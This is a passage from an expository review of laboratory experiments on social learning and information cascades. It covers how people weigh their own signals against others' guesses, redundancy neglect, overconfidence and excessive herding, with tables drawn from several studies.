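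The median contradicts the simplest reading of the 2.46 that Goeree and colleagues estimated from guesses. A person whose beliefs gave their own ball that much weight would say 89 percent after drawing it. Some of those who said 70 may have repeated the number in the instructions, but people who drew a ball for B clustered around 30, which takes a little more thought. Dominitz and Hung (2009) also collected beliefs, in a standard cascade game, and they too found that people did not overweight their private information, according to *Belief Error and Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Çelen, Geng and Li, 2020).

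The median second person gave their predecessor's statement 0.94 times the weight of a ball, but a quarter of second people gave it 0.13 or less, so their first belief was at most 53 percent. Hardly any of this discount was justified, because only 3.5 percent of first people moved in the wrong direction after seeing their ball. A second person who knew this would have said 69 percent instead of 70.

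The weight people gave a predecessor's statement also depended on the number they saw. The median weight was 0.48 when the statement was between 50 and 67 percent, 0.89 when it was between 67 and 83, and 1.31 when it was above 83. Everybody knew that all balls were equally accurate, so a statement of 55 percent and one of 95 percent gave the same information, that the predecessor had probably drawn a ball for A. People seem to have read a statement near 50 percent as a sign that the predecessor was confused.

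### When one's own ball disagrees

The most surprising result is about the second person's own ball. The table lists the median weights and the range that contains the middle half.

| What the person is weighing | Median weight | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Own ball, with nothing else to go on | 1.00 | 0.73 to 2.05 |
| Predecessor's statement | 0.94 | 0.13 to 1.40 |
| Own ball, when it confirms the first belief | 0.96 | 0.54 to 1.35 |
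| Own ball, when it contradicts the first belief | 1.70 | 1.00 to 2.73 |
| Control: second ball confirms the first belief | 1.30 | 0.64 to 2.48 |
| Control: second ball contradicts the first belief | 1.00 | 0.93 to 1.76 |

Suppose a person first believes there is a 70 percent chance of A, which is odds of 7:3. A Bayesian who then sees a ball for B multiplies the odds by 3/7, which brings them to 1:1 and the belief to 50 percent. A person who gives the ball a weight of 1.70 multiplies the odds by (3/7)^1.7, or about 0.24, which brings them to 0.55:1 and the belief to 36 percent. If the ball is for A instead, a Bayesian and a person with a weight of 0.96 both say 84 percent.

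More than 70 percent of the beliefs stated after a contrary ball were on that ball's side of 50 percent. People also gave the contrary ball more weight when their first belief was stronger. The weight was 0.96 for people whose first belief was between 50 and 67 percent, 1.68 for those between 67 and 83 percent, and 3.34 for those above 83 percent. The next table applies these weights to three starting points.

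| First belief | Bayesian belief after a contrary ball | Belief with the median weight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 40% |
| 70% | 50% | 36% |
| 90% | 79% | 35% |

Whatever their initial estimate, these people end up between 35 and 40 percent. Someone who had seen only the contrary ball would say 30 percent, so after seeing it they seem to disregard most of what they had learned from their predecessor.

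Experiments that record only guesses estimate the signal weight from the situations in which people overreact, and they provide little evidence about cases in which the ball and the history agree. De Filippis and colleagues conclude that overweighting private information is not a general feature of how people update.

Several familiar explanations do not fit these results. Risk aversion would pull people toward 50 after conflicting evidence, but most went past 50. Confirmation bias would make people discount evidence against their opinion, but they overweighted it. Base-rate neglect should affect confirming balls too, and should also appear in the control, where people did not overweight contrary balls.

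Careless typing is a more serious worry. If someone who believed 60 percent entered 70, a later answer based on the 60 would look like an overreaction to a contrary ball or an underreaction to a confirming one. But such errors should lower the weight on confirming balls about as much as they raise the weight on contrary ones, and the weight on confirming balls was almost exactly 1. They should also have affected the control, where subjects typed the same kinds of numbers on the same keyboard.

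### Why one opinion of the predecessor is not enough

A contrary ball gives the second person no reason to trust the first one less, although doing so sounds like good Bayesian reasoning.

Suppose the second person thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the first person answers at random. A statement in favor of A then raises the second person's belief in A only to 66 percent, which already accounts for the distrust. A ball for B multiplies the odds by 3/7 and lowers the belief to 45 percent, while a ball for A would multiply them by 7/3. These multipliers are equally strong and don't depend on the predecessor's carelessness, which has no effect on which ball is drawn next. A Bayesian with any single opinion about the predecessor, however harsh, should therefore give confirming and contrary balls the same weight.

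The contrary ball does raise the chance that the first person was careless, from 20 to 23 percent. But it does so only by making A less likely, which the 45 percent already takes into account. A person who recalculated their first belief using 23 percent instead of 20 would be counting the ball twice. Even that error would lower the final answer by less than a percentage point, far less than the observed swing.

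De Filippis and colleagues propose that people hold a range of possible opinions of their predecessor, called *multiple priors*, rather than a single opinion. In their account, people adopt whichever end of the range fits the evidence better each time they learn something.

In the extreme case, the range of beliefs about a predecessor runs from "certainly careful" to "certainly random". A person sees a statement of 70, finds it plausible that a careful person said it, and so says 70 too. Then they draw a contrary ball. A careful predecessor's statement disagrees with the next ball 42 percent of the time, and a random one disagrees half the time, so the evidence now fits "random" slightly better. The person switches to "certainly random", ignores the predecessor's 70, and says 30 based on their own ball alone. An experimenter who assumes that this person is updating from 70 calculates a signal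 weight of 2. If the ball had confirmed the first belief, the person would have kept trusting the predecessor and said 84, which gives a weight of 1. The person counts their own ball once in both cases, and the calculated weights differ because the contrary ball changes their opinion of the predecessor.

In the general version, people switch opinions when the evidence that their predecessor is careful falls below some threshold, and the range of opinions can be narrower. The estimated range runs from no chance to a 30 percent chance that the predecessor answers at random. A model with one fixed opinion puts the chance at 30 percent, which implies that people who go first lean the wrong way 15 percent of the time, more than four times the true rate.

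The model with a range has more parameters, so it was bound to fit better. To test whether the extra parameters alone could explain the improvement, De Filippis and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets from the model with one opinion and fitted both models to each. Fewer than 1 percent of the simulations produced an improvement as large as the one in the real data.

Switching predicts the direction of the error but probably explains only part of its size, because the estimated range is too narrow. Suppose a person reads balls at their true strength and at first trusts the predecessor completely, with a first belief of 70 percent. If a contrary ball makes them switch to a 30 percent chance of randomness, their belief falls to about 45 percent, while the median weight implies 36. The model also predicts that a confirming ball will often make people start trusting a middling statement they had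 doubted, and De Filippis and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't show this.

Another treatment, with 56 people, tested this more directly. The second person had to state the chance that the first had drawn a ball for A, that is, how far they trusted the first person to react sensibly. The median answer after the first statement was 90 percent. A contrary ball should reduce this to 87, but with the median weight in this treatment it falls to 79, and the most common answer after a contrary ball was 50. After a confirming ball, people's answers were very close to the Bayesian ones. So people change their minds about a predecessor far too readily when the evidence conflicts.

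### Do people expect others to be worse at this?

People who read their own ball correctly but discount others' guesses may do so because they expect others to misjudge their balls. Çelen, Geng and Li tested this in 2014 with 100 students at Xiamen University in China. Each student drew one ball, guessed the urn, and then named the most they would pay for more information. In some rounds the information was one or three more balls, and in others it was the first guesses of one or three other students, each of whom had seen a single ball. A correct final guess paid 300 tokens.

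If everyone guesses the urn that matches their ball, the two offers are worth the same. A single extra item of either kind is worth nothing to a Bayesian, because at most it brings the odds back to even. Three items are worth something, because all three may contradict the first ball. The table covers the three sessions in which participants did not learn after each round which urn was correct. I calculated the third row assuming that other people's guesses matched their balls as often as they did in the experiment.

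| For three more items | q = 0.6 | q = 0.75 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guesses that matched the ball | 87% | 96% | 97% |
| Value of balls to a Bayesian, in tokens | 14 | 28 | 22 |
| Value of others' guesses to a Bayesian who knows their error rate | 9 | 25 | 20 |
| Average price offered for balls | 94 | 97 | 98 |
| Average price offered for others' guesses | 74 | 76 | 79 |

People offered about a fifth less for guesses than for balls. Some discount is sensible because other people make mistakes, but the right discount falls from 39 percent for the weakest balls to 9 percent for the strongest. Participants applied about the same discount at every level of precision. They seem to have been generally reluctant to pay for other people's judgments, without considering how hard each judgment was.

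The prices were also three to eight times what the information was worth, and people bid around 50 tokens for a single extra item that was worth nothing. This makes the price levels hard to interpret, though the comparison between balls and guesses is still valid if people overbid equally for both. A smaller concern is that each block of rounds offered balls before guesses, so any general decline in prices over a session would add to the gap, but the results from the last 24 rounds were similar.

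To explain the pattern, Çelen, Geng and Li built a *belief error* model. In this model, a person's belief is right on average but varies randomly around the Bayesian belief, and the person knows this. Another ball then has some value even when it would have none in theory, because it gives an unsure person a second chance to get the answer right. The model also includes each person's view of how much other people's beliefs vary. By the model's estimates, people were right to expect errors from others but, on average, considerably overestimated their size.

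In the two sessions where participants learned which urn was right after every round, they offered less, and the gap between their prices for balls and for guesses narrowed. With the strongest balls, they offered an average of 35 tokens for three balls and 32 for three guesses. Participants differed widely, and some valued others' guesses more than balls.

Foroughifar's experiment tests distrust more directly, because it changes only what people know about the other person. Participants guessed which of two boxes was in use. In 21 rounds they saw a ball from the box, and in another 21 they saw the guess of a *neighbor*, an earlier participant who had seen one ball and was paid for guessing correctly. The boxes had many different mixtures of black and white balls. Because the neighbors took part separately, nobody had a reason to guess in a way that would help someone later in line, a motive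 that complicates the usual game.

Participants neglected the neighbor's guess more than they neglected an equally informative ball of their own. In a second treatment, a computer replaced the neighbor, and the instructions explained that it picked the box with more balls of the color it had seen. Participants then neglected others' guesses significantly less. In another treatment, participants saw both the neighbor's guess and the neighbor's ball, and the difference between learning from a neighbor and learning from one's own ball was no longer significant.

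This is the pattern to expect if people distrust the neighbor's judgment and do not overrate their own draw. A nonsignificant difference may still be real, and a design with one neighbor gives little evidence about how people treat a long line of them. But the finding agrees with the median weight of 1.00 that De Filippis and colleagues measured for a person's own draw. When people have only one other person to learn from, they usually err by giving that person's judgment too little weight.

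### Beliefs during a longer run

In a line of six people, an experimenter can also check whether confidence stops rising once a cascade begins. *Does Cascade Behavior in Information Cascades Reflect Bayesian Updating?* (Oberhammer and Stiehler, 2001) tested this with 48 people at Humboldt University in Berlin, who played the urn game with q = 0.6. Each person made a guess and named the most they would pay for a ticket worth 100 if the guess was correct.

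Fifteen of the 48 people always made the guess that theory recommends, so an experimenter who saw only guesses would call them Bayesian. The table compares their average prices with the beliefs of a Bayesian and the beliefs of someone who counts every guess as a ball.

| Guesses seen | Ball | Average price | Bayesian belief | Belief if counting every guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | a | 45 | 60% | 60% |
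| A | a | 55 | 69% | 69% |
| AA | a | 60 | 77% | 77% |
| AAA | a | 79 | 77% | 84% |
| AAAA | a | 77 | 77% | 88% |
| AAAAA | a | 68 | 77% | 92% |
| AA | b | 48 | 60% | 60% |
| AAA | b | 61 | 60% | 69% |
| AAAA | b | 59 | 60% | 77% |
| AAAAA | b | 59 | 60% | 84% |

The prices fit neither column. If people understood that a cascade had started, prices would stay flat from the third place on, but they jump after the third A. If people counted guesses, prices would keep climbing, but they level off and may even fall. The jump is also much larger than the evidence justifies. Only 62 percent of people who held a b after seeing AA copied the earlier guesses, so a third A revealed a little about the ball its guesser had drawn. At these rates, it should have raised the confidence of someone holding a b by roughly two points, but their average price rose by 13.

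Oberhammer and Stiehler suggest two interpretations. People may doubt the first two guessers and need a third before they are convinced, or they may trust the early guesses and realize only later that people further down the line are copying. The copying rates fit the first interpretation somewhat better. Among all participants with a contrary ball, 62 percent copied after two A's, 69 percent after three, and about 90 percent after four or five.

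Both readings rest on little data. The prices come from 15 people and vary widely, with standard deviations of around 20 for most rows. Prices are also only a rough guide to beliefs. Using a questionnaire after the experiment, Oberhammer and Stiehler could check whether 30 people offered more when they felt more certain, and 27 of them did. The other 18 people kept their prices or their probabilities constant, so their prices can't be interpreted.

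*Can You Believe Your Neighbors' Behaviors?* also reports that people take little information from guesses made inside a cascade, apparently because they recognize that others are copying. Outside cascades, where a guess and a ball are equally informative, participants relied more on their own ball. If both findings are right, many people are better at recognizing that late guesses are copies, which is supposedly harder, than at giving an early guess as much weight as their own ball.

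In *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021) compare the two errors in an experiment where people state their beliefs in turn. Each person sees the earlier statements and a private signal. Stated beliefs distinguish the theories much more clearly than guesses do. Suppose each ball indicates the right answer 70 percent of the time and the first four people draw a, a, b and b. The fourth person should state a belief of 50 percent, because the two a's and two b's cancel out.

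Under full redundancy neglect, the fourth person counts the first ball four times and the second twice, against one b from the third person and one of their own. This gives odds of about 30:1 and a stated belief of 97 percent. An overconfident fourth person, who infers the earlier balls correctly but gives their own a weight of 1.7, states a belief of 36 percent. Redundancy neglect pushes beliefs toward the earliest balls, while overconfidence pushes them toward the person's own ball.

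Angrisani and colleagues found that behavior fit the overconfidence model, in which people give too much weight to their own signal relative to other people's. Three of the same economists and a colleague found that people weigh a lone ball correctly. Both findings can be true because "overconfidence" here describes relative weights, so people who read their own ball correctly but give their predecessors too little credit will also look overconfident.

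The result is evidence against strong redundancy neglect in this setting, where people see a full list of numbers from predecessors they may not trust. It doesn't show that people would properly discount repeated information from a source they trusted, and it doesn't rule out the weaker form of the error that Eyster and Rabin define. Experiments that make redundant information more prominent do find redundancy neglect.

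## Experiments in which copying can be the mistake

In the standard urn game, copying the majority is right after a lead of two guesses and costs little or nothing after a lead of one, so experimenters can hardly detect too much copying. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, point out that participants in that game can depart from equilibrium only by following others too little. Eyster and colleagues add that in such experiments even people who ignore the redundancy in others' guesses almost always make the better-paying guess. The pooled data come largely from games of this kind, so they could show people copying too little but were unlikely to show them copying too much.

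To catch excessive copying, an experimenter needs a game in which it loses money.

### Adding up numbers one at a time

Eyster and colleagues built such a game by replacing Bayes' rule with addition. A computer tossed 100 coins for each of 168 students at University College London and showed each student a private signal, the number of heads minus the number of tails. Participants then estimated the sum of their own signal and all earlier participants' signals, and everyone who moved later saw the estimate. An exact answer paid £24, and each point of error cost 25 pence, so a miss of 96 or more paid nothing. Participants made six estimates each and were paid for one chosen at random.

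Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so an entry here corresponds to a stated belief in the urn game. But participants don't need to know any statistics, so mistakes in probability can't get mixed up with mistakes in interpreting other people.

In the first treatment, twelve people moved one at a time, twice each. The last entry already contains all the earlier signals, so a Bayesian adds their own signal to it. If the first three signals are 6, −4 and 10, the entries should be 6, 2 and 12. A third person with full redundancy neglect adds their own signal to the sum of all the earlier entries, which counts the 6 twice, and enters 18.

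From the fourth turn on, 332 of 441 entries (75 percent) were correct, equaling the last entry plus the participant's own signal. Another 32 matched the participant's own signal alone, and only 19 matched the sum of all the numbers the participant had seen. Participants earned £18.25 on average, more than the £16.99 they would have earned by entering only their own signals.

But one person's mistake stays in every later total, so only 17 percent of those late entries were exactly right. Of all the wrong entries, 72 percent were off in the direction that redundancy neglect predicts. In one game, several people added up all the earlier entries and pushed the total past 1,800 before others brought it back toward zero.

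Eyster and colleagues simulated a line of 48 turns to see whether the damage grows. The last player earned £8.26 on average, compared with £11.87 for someone who used only their own signals. The simulation probably exaggerates the damage because it assumes that 11 percent of players add up every entry. In the paper's table, only 25 of 404 classifiable entries, about 6 percent, fit that rule.

### Four at a time

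In the second treatment, four people moved at once in each of six rounds. They saw every entry from earlier rounds but not what the other three were entering.

The second group has an easy task, since each person adds the four entries they see to their own signal. The third group's task is much harder. Call the sum of the first four signals F and the sum of the next four G. Each of the four second-round entries includes F, so together they add up to 4F + G. The third group needs F + G, so it has to subtract 3F, three times the sum of the first-round entries.

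Suppose each of the four people in the first round enters 10, and each of the four in the second round enters 28. A second-round player with a signal of zero would have entered 40, so each of them must have drawn −12. The signals so far sum to 40 − 48, or −8. A Bayesian in the third round therefore starts from −8, even though all eight entries were positive, while someone who adds up the entries starts from 152.

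In the third round, 29 of 84 entries (35 percent) matched the Bayesian answer and 18 matched the sum of everything. The Bayesian answer in later rounds requires subtracting and adding back still larger multiples, up to 81 times the first-round entries. In those rounds, only 24 of 252 entries (10 percent) matched the Bayesian answer, and 59 (23 percent) matched the sum of everything. The table shows a game that Eyster and colleagues picked as typical. No player's own signal in that game was larger than 18 in either direction, so the right entries were never far from the middle column.

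| Round | Sum of all earlier signals | The four entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | −8, −10, −6, 6 |
| 2 | −18 | −20, −36, 2, −18 |
| 3 | −10 | −24, −98, −12, −96 |
| 4 | −22 | −24, −150, −34, −26 |
| 5 | −22 | −16, −40, −584, −534 |
| 6 | −12 | −34, −1,654, −2,046, −1,732 |

Two people in the third round added up all eight earlier entries, and two came close to the right answer. By the end, three of the four were off by more than a thousand. The entry of −2,046 came from someone who applied the Bayesian formula perfectly, but to numbers that already contained other people's errors, and the formula is right only if everyone before has also used it.

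Across all the games, the average size of a last-round entry was more than 600, although the true total was usually between 10 and 70. A first-round signal should count once in every later entry, but by the sixth round it counted about 20 times. Participants earned £14.93 on average but would have earned £18.32 by entering their own signals. In the last three rounds, the figures were £8.90 and £16.60. Eyster and colleagues calculated that participants would have done best by shrinking what they inferred from others by 98 percent, which means almost ignoring them.

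The most extreme entries are weak evidence of how sure people were, since a miss of 2,000 cost them no more money than a miss of 96. Participants also got no feedback until the end of the session, but they still seem to have worked out part of the answer. Only 1 of 28 third-round entries was based on the correct subtraction in the first game of a session, compared with 16 of 28 in the third game. Entries in the last rounds didn't get any less extreme, but many people could evidently solve the simplest case.

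The gap between the treatments suggests that people do well in a line mostly because the obvious strategy, updating from the last person, happens to be correct. Few settings outside the laboratory work this way. For example, passengers on the same flight rate the airline at the same time, after reading the same earlier ratings, so a reader of those ratings faces the third group's problem.

### A strong ball against a run of guesses

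Copying can also be a mistake in the urn game itself if some participants get more informative draws than the people they watch. Because cascades are fragile, a well-informed participant who chooses later should be able to ignore one.

Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues tested this in a 2010 experiment on the fragility of cascades. One group of participants guessed publicly in turn. A second, better-informed group saw these guesses and then made their own, which in equilibrium should always match their signals. But when their signals contradicted a cascade, they followed their signals only about a third of the time, and only about 15 percent of the time after five or more identical guesses. Their stated beliefs also grew firmer with each further guess, although guesses inside a cascade add no information.

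This apparently strong evidence of excessive copying may reflect mistakes that cost participants little money. March and Ziegelmeyer later wrote that in every earlier experiment with excessive copying, following one's own signal had paid at best slightly more than following the others. People who are nearly indifferent between the two have little reason not to copy.

March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer's 2012 experiment, which had almost 20,000 decisions, gave the private guessers balls that were weak, medium or strong evidence. Participants lost much more money by copying when they should have trusted their own balls than by making the opposite mistake. In half the sessions, computers replaced the people whose guesses were public. The private guessers then made the better choice 84 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent when they watched people.

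*Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, by March and Ziegelmeyer, has the clearest version of this design. In each round of their first experiment, the true state had a 55 percent chance of being blue and a 45 percent chance of being orange. Seven *observed* players each drew a ball that matched the state 14 times in 21, and their guesses appeared one by one on everybody's screen. Eight *unobserved* players saw these guesses, but nobody saw theirs. The unobserved players' balls matched the state 14 times in 21 in the first part of the session, 18 times in the second and 12 times in the third. Unobserved players kept the same ball and guessed again after every new public guess, and one of these guesses counted for a prize of one euro.

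A strong ball is right 18 times in 21, which gives odds of 6:1. The odds are 2:1 for a medium ball and 4:3 for a weak one. By March and Ziegelmeyer's estimates, a run of public guesses, however long, carried at most as much evidence as two medium balls, or 4:1. The starting odds of 11:9 for blue raise this to about 4.9:1 for a run of blue guesses. Both figures are below 6:1, so a person with a strong ball should never copy. A strong orange ball is still right about 55 percent of the time against a long blue run, and a strong blue ball is right about 65 percent of the time against a long orange run because the starting odds also favor blue.

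The table shows how often unobserved players went against their own ball, grouped by how far the public guesses led in the other direction. It also shows the estimated chance that copying was right, given how the observed players actually behaved. The figures average over blue and orange balls, except the last, which covers only orange balls.

| Lead against own ball | Weak ball: copied | Copying right | Medium ball: copied | Copying right | Strong ball: copied | Copying right |
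|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 60% | 30% | 47% | 4% | 24% |
| 2 | 82% | 74% | 72% | 58% | 18% | 33% |
| 3 | 88% | 74% | 82% | 58% | 36% | 33% |
| 4 | 91% | 77% | 89% | 57% | 50% | 32% |
| 5 or more | 94% | 75% | 91% | 58% | 53% | 38% |

Once one option leads by two guesses, a larger lead hardly changes the chance that copying is right, because later guessers are mostly copying too. Participants still became more willing to copy as the lead grew. With strong balls, about half of them joined a majority of four or more, although this won only about a third of the time. With a one-euro prize, each such decision cost about 36 cents on average.

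These choices also give a rough idea of how strongly people treated a run as evidence. A strong blue ball and the starting odds together give odds of 7.3:1 for blue. About half of the people in this position switched when orange led by four, so if random mistakes played no part, the median person treated that lead as evidence of about 7:1 for orange. Judging by how the observed players guessed, the correct figure was about 2.6:1. Counting each guess as a ball would have given 16:1. The typical participant seems to discount repeated guesses, but not nearly enough, which is the weaker form of redundancy neglect that Eyster and Rabin define.

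Before they saw any public guesses, people with strong balls made the better guess 98 percent of the time. In later periods they did so only 92 percent of the time, even though most of them saw guesses that agreed with their ball. March and Ziegelmeyer conclude that these participants would have been better off with no chance to learn from others, as in the four-at-a-time game.

The same participants also copied too little when they held weak balls. After a single contrary guess, copying was right 60 percent of the time, but only 53 percent copied. A fixed signal weight can't produce both errors, because it would have to be above 1 for weak balls and below 1 for strong ones. Among the 72 unobserved players, 32 percent followed a roughly optimal rule, 36 percent copied too much, and 31 percent relied too much on their own balls. Players outside the group that generally copied too much still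 joined long runs against a strong ball fairly often.

### Where the mistake comes in

People may overrate a run of guesses because they combine evidence badly, think that copied guesses reveal balls, or have the wrong idea of how the guessers behave. March and Ziegelmeyer ran three more experiments to separate these errors. They kept the weak, medium and strong balls for the unobserved players and changed who made the public guesses.

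In Experiment 2, computers made the public guesses, and participants knew that each computer simply named the color of its ball. Seeing the guesses was therefore the same as seeing the balls, so any error had to come from how participants combined the clues. The computers' balls were weak evidence, so that long runs would not quickly outweigh a participant's own ball. People with a strong ball should have followed it until the public balls against it outnumbered those for it by six or seven. But 31 percent went against their own ball when the margin was three, and 52 percent did when it was four or more.

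In Experiment 3, the computers had medium balls and played the equilibrium strategy, copying once a cascade began. Each participant received a printed table listing what a computer would guess after every history with either ball, so participants could look up the computers' strategy instead of working it out. If the two rows for a history showed the same guess, that guess revealed nothing about the computer's ball. Even so, the share who copied against a strong ball rose from 23 percent at a lead of one to 53 percent at a lead of four, while the chance that copying was right rose only from 27 to 30 percent.

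In Experiment 4 people made the public guesses again, so the participants also had to judge how sensibly those people behaved.

| | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the public guesses | Computers that name their own ball | Computers that play the equilibrium | People |
| Possible errors | Combining clues | Also inferring balls from guesses | Also beliefs about other people |
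| Chance that copying is right when half the players with strong balls copy | 41% | 31% | 40% |
| Players close to the optimal rule | 54% | 38% | 15% |
| Players who copy too much | 14% | 44% | 34% |
| Players who stick to their own ball too much | 32% | 16% | 49% |

Comparing Experiments 2 and 3 suggests that faulty inference adds a lot to excessive copying. At the point where half the players copied, following a strong ball was about 1.4 times as rewarding as copying in Experiment 2 and about 2.25 times as rewarding in Experiment 3. Because the printed table showed what each guess revealed, March and Ziegelmeyer doubt that limited depth of reasoning is the cause. They propose that a guess of blue simply brings a blue ball to mind. Participants may also not have consulted the table. The comparison is imperfect because the computers had weak balls in one experiment and medium balls in the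 other, and long runs were much rarer in the first.

When participants watched people instead of computers, those with strong balls copied less, so doubts about others partly protected them from their own mistakes. But participants with weak or medium balls became too reluctant to copy after short runs. With a weak blue ball, only 43 percent followed a single orange guess, although doing so won 54 percent of the time. In Experiments 2 and 3, where there was no reason to distrust anyone, people with weak and medium balls had learned quite well. False beliefs about how often others err would produce this pattern.

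March and Ziegelmeyer also fitted a model with all three errors to each participant in Experiment 4. More than a quarter of the participants gave the public evidence a quarter of its proper weight or less, and almost a sixth gave it at least one and a half times its proper weight. Beliefs about others hardly matter in this model, since letting people think that others are more or less careful than themselves raises its predictive score only from 76.4 to 76.8 percent. This seems to conflict with the difference between Experiments 3 and 4, which should come only from beliefs about the guessers. The errors in the model can substitute for one another when the researcher has only guesses to fit, so the comparison between experiments is probably better evidence of whether these beliefs matter.

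### Guesses that other people will see

Players copied less when others could see their choices. In March and Ziegelmeyer's first experiment, observed players and unobserved players with medium balls had equally good information. But when copying won between 50 and 60 percent of the time, 73 percent of the unobserved players copied, compared with only 45 percent of the observed players.

March and Ziegelmeyer (2016), in *Altruistic Observational Learning*, argue that observed players follow their own balls partly to inform those who come after them. Their model adds altruism to quantal response. With λ = 5, when a player's ball contradicts a single earlier guess, a selfish player follows the ball 65 percent of the time, and a player who values everyone else's winnings at a quarter of their own does so 87 percent of the time. After two contrary guesses the figures are 50 and 59 percent. After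 four or more they are almost the same, because copying then earns too much to give up.

In the first experiment, observed players copied less than unobserved ones when copying paid moderately well, and equally often when it paid a lot. Players who guessed later gained more than the observed players gave up by copying less. In a second experiment, participants could learn how others played because they also saw the balls behind each public guess at the end of the round. The effect was stronger with this added information.

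Goeree and colleagues had considered altruism as an explanation for their results and rejected it. Someone near the front of a long line has more people to help, but the signal weight did not differ significantly between early and late positions, or between lines of 20 and 40. March and Ziegelmeyer reply that this test depends heavily on the details of the fitted model. When they applied Weizsäcker's method, which needs no such model, to earlier experiments, guesses in long lines revealed more about the balls people had drawn than guesses in short lines did.

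The evidence for altruism probably comes from fewer participants than it seems to, because the 2016 and 2018 papers both describe nine sessions of nearly the same design at the same Munich laboratory and so probably share data. In Experiment 4 of the 2018 paper, unobserved players with medium balls followed their own ball as much as observed players did, though participants in that experiment answered many more hypothetical questions, which may have changed how they played. Still, some of the reluctance to copy in ordinary urn games is probably generosity. Unobserved players with medium balls were more likely than not to copy once copying won about 55 percent of the time, compared with a corrected threshold of 61 percent in the pooled data, where others usually saw the guesses.

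### Learning from what nobody did

People often see who bought a product but not who looked at it and walked away. Cavatorta and colleagues studied this case with 195 participants in groups of 3, 10 or 19. Each participant received a signal, correct 70 percent of the time, about whether a project was good or bad, and chose whether to invest. Investing in a good project or staying out of a bad one paid £7 in the rounds that counted. Participants saw how many earlier people had invested, but not how many had declined or their own place in line. They chose whether to invest for every possible combination of signal and number of earlier investments.

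In these experiments, people can copy too much or too little. In equilibrium, someone with a bad signal should invest after seeing at least two investments in a group of 3, four in a group of 10, or seven in a group of 19. Someone with a good signal should invest even if nobody else has. Seeing no investments is evidence against the project, but it may only mean that the person is early in the line. If everyone plays the equilibrium, the odds for someone with a good signal who sees no investments are 1.48:1 in favor of the project in a group of 3, 1.03:1 in a group of 10, and 1.001:1 in a group of 19.

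Participants with a good signal and a count of zero invested 71 percent of the time in groups of 3, but only 46 percent in groups of 10 and 41 percent in groups of 19. In the larger groups, most followed the apparent lack of interest instead of their own signal.

At the equilibrium odds, this mistake would barely reduce expected earnings. But participants invested less readily than the equilibrium predicts, which makes a count of zero weaker evidence against the project. In groups of 10, participants who saw a count of zero invested 46 percent of the time with a good signal and 15 percent of the time with a bad one. At those rates, a good signal and a count of zero put the odds at about 1.6:1 in favor of the project, so investing had a 62 percent chance of being right, compared with 38 percent for staying out.

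When participants had a bad signal and enough others had invested to justify copying, they invested 86 percent of the time in groups of 3, 66 percent in groups of 10 and 55 percent in groups of 19. In the larger groups, they gave too much weight to seeing no investments and too little to seeing investments. Both mistakes lead to too few investments, so general pessimism about the project would explain them without any special error in learning from others. Cavatorta and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking participants to predict whether the project was good or bad, without using the word "invest". Participants may also have read zero as a very low number because their screens listed every count up to 18.

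In some games the right choice is to follow the minority. Suppose some people know which option is right, while the others know nothing and copy the person before them. Then anyone who chooses B after an A must know that B is right. Steven Callander and Johannes Hörner showed that when people see only how many chose each option, a rational latecomer may therefore do better to join the smaller group. March and Ziegelmeyer report that Christoph Brunner and Goeree tested this and found that participants went with the majority. But given how the other participants played, following the majority was close to the best response, so it cost them little, unlike joining a run against a strong ball.

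### Why stated beliefs point the other way

Angrisani and colleagues found that overconfidence explains stated beliefs better than redundancy neglect does, which seems to contradict these experiments. Differences in design explain part of the conflict. Angrisani and colleagues' participants moved one at a time and stated a number, as in the first treatment of Eyster and colleagues, where most people also avoided redundancy neglect. The severe errors appeared when four people moved at once and participants needed more than the last number to answer correctly.

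The strength of the balls also matters. Everyone in the experiment by Angrisani and colleagues had equally accurate signals. With weak and medium balls, March and Ziegelmeyer's participants also relied too much on their own signals after short runs when the guessers were people. March and Ziegelmeyer see this result as agreeing with that of Angrisani and colleagues, since both point to a low opinion of other people's judgment. Their participants copied too much mainly with strong balls and leads of three or more. This is compatible with the other result, because the same person can easily distrust the first two guessers and still give too much weight to the choices of six.

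Distrust of other people's guesses may also hide redundancy neglect. In March and Ziegelmeyer's experiments, more participants copied too much when the guessers were computers known to be competent than when they were people.

March and Ziegelmeyer also collected guesses differently. Each participant kept the same ball and had to guess again whenever a new public guess appeared, so some may have felt that the new guess was supposed to change their answer. This can't explain why participants who entered sums four at a time added up so much repeated information, since they moved only twice per game.

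Asking for beliefs instead of guesses doesn't seem to explain the difference. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues also asked for beliefs in their fragility experiment, and found that confidence rose with the length of a cascade. But their participants saw only guesses, while those of Angrisani and colleagues saw stated probabilities. A person who sees 70 percent, then 84, then 70 again can tell that each number builds on the one before, but four A's in a row don't show this. An experimenter could test whether this matters by showing half the participants the guesses made by a line of people and the other half the probabilities those same people stated, and giving both halves strong balls that contradict the line.

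## Experiments on choosing sources and on learning together over many rounds

In most of the games described so far, participants got both a private signal and the history of others' guesses for free. Their guesses show how they combined the two, but not whether they thought other people's guesses were worth having. Experimenters can test this by charging for one source or making participants choose between them. Participants decide before seeing the ball or the guesses, so their decision depends on how useful they expect each source to be.

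### Paying for a ball

Kübler and Weizsäcker let participants see the earlier guesses for free but charged a small fee for drawing a ball. In equilibrium, only the first person pays. Suppose q = 2/3 and the first person buys a ball and guesses A. Drawing a b would only bring the second person back to even odds. Since no ball could make B the better guess, the second person should save the fee and guess A. The third person knows this, learns nothing from the second guess, and faces the same decision at the same odds. Everyone therefore copies the first person, whose guess is right two times in three.

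Participants bought too many balls, and the equilibrium predicted their behavior poorly. They bought fewer as a run of identical guesses went on, but still more than they should have.

Distrust would explain both facts. Suppose the second person thinks that the first, with probability e, mistakenly names the urn that their ball did not indicate. Copying then wins with probability 2/3 − e/3. Buying a ball and following it wins with probability 2/3, so the ball is worth e/3 of the prize, or 10 percent if the believed error rate is 30 percent. At the same error rate, a ball is worth about 4 percent of the prize to a third person who sees AA and assumes that both earlier people used their own balls. It is worth nothing to a fourth who sees AAA, because three unreliable A choices outweigh one b ball.

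Kübler and Weizsäcker's estimates, described earlier, also imply that people mostly overlook copying by those ahead of them. This error can't be why they bought so much information, because someone who treats two A choices in a row as two separate draws has even less use for a third.

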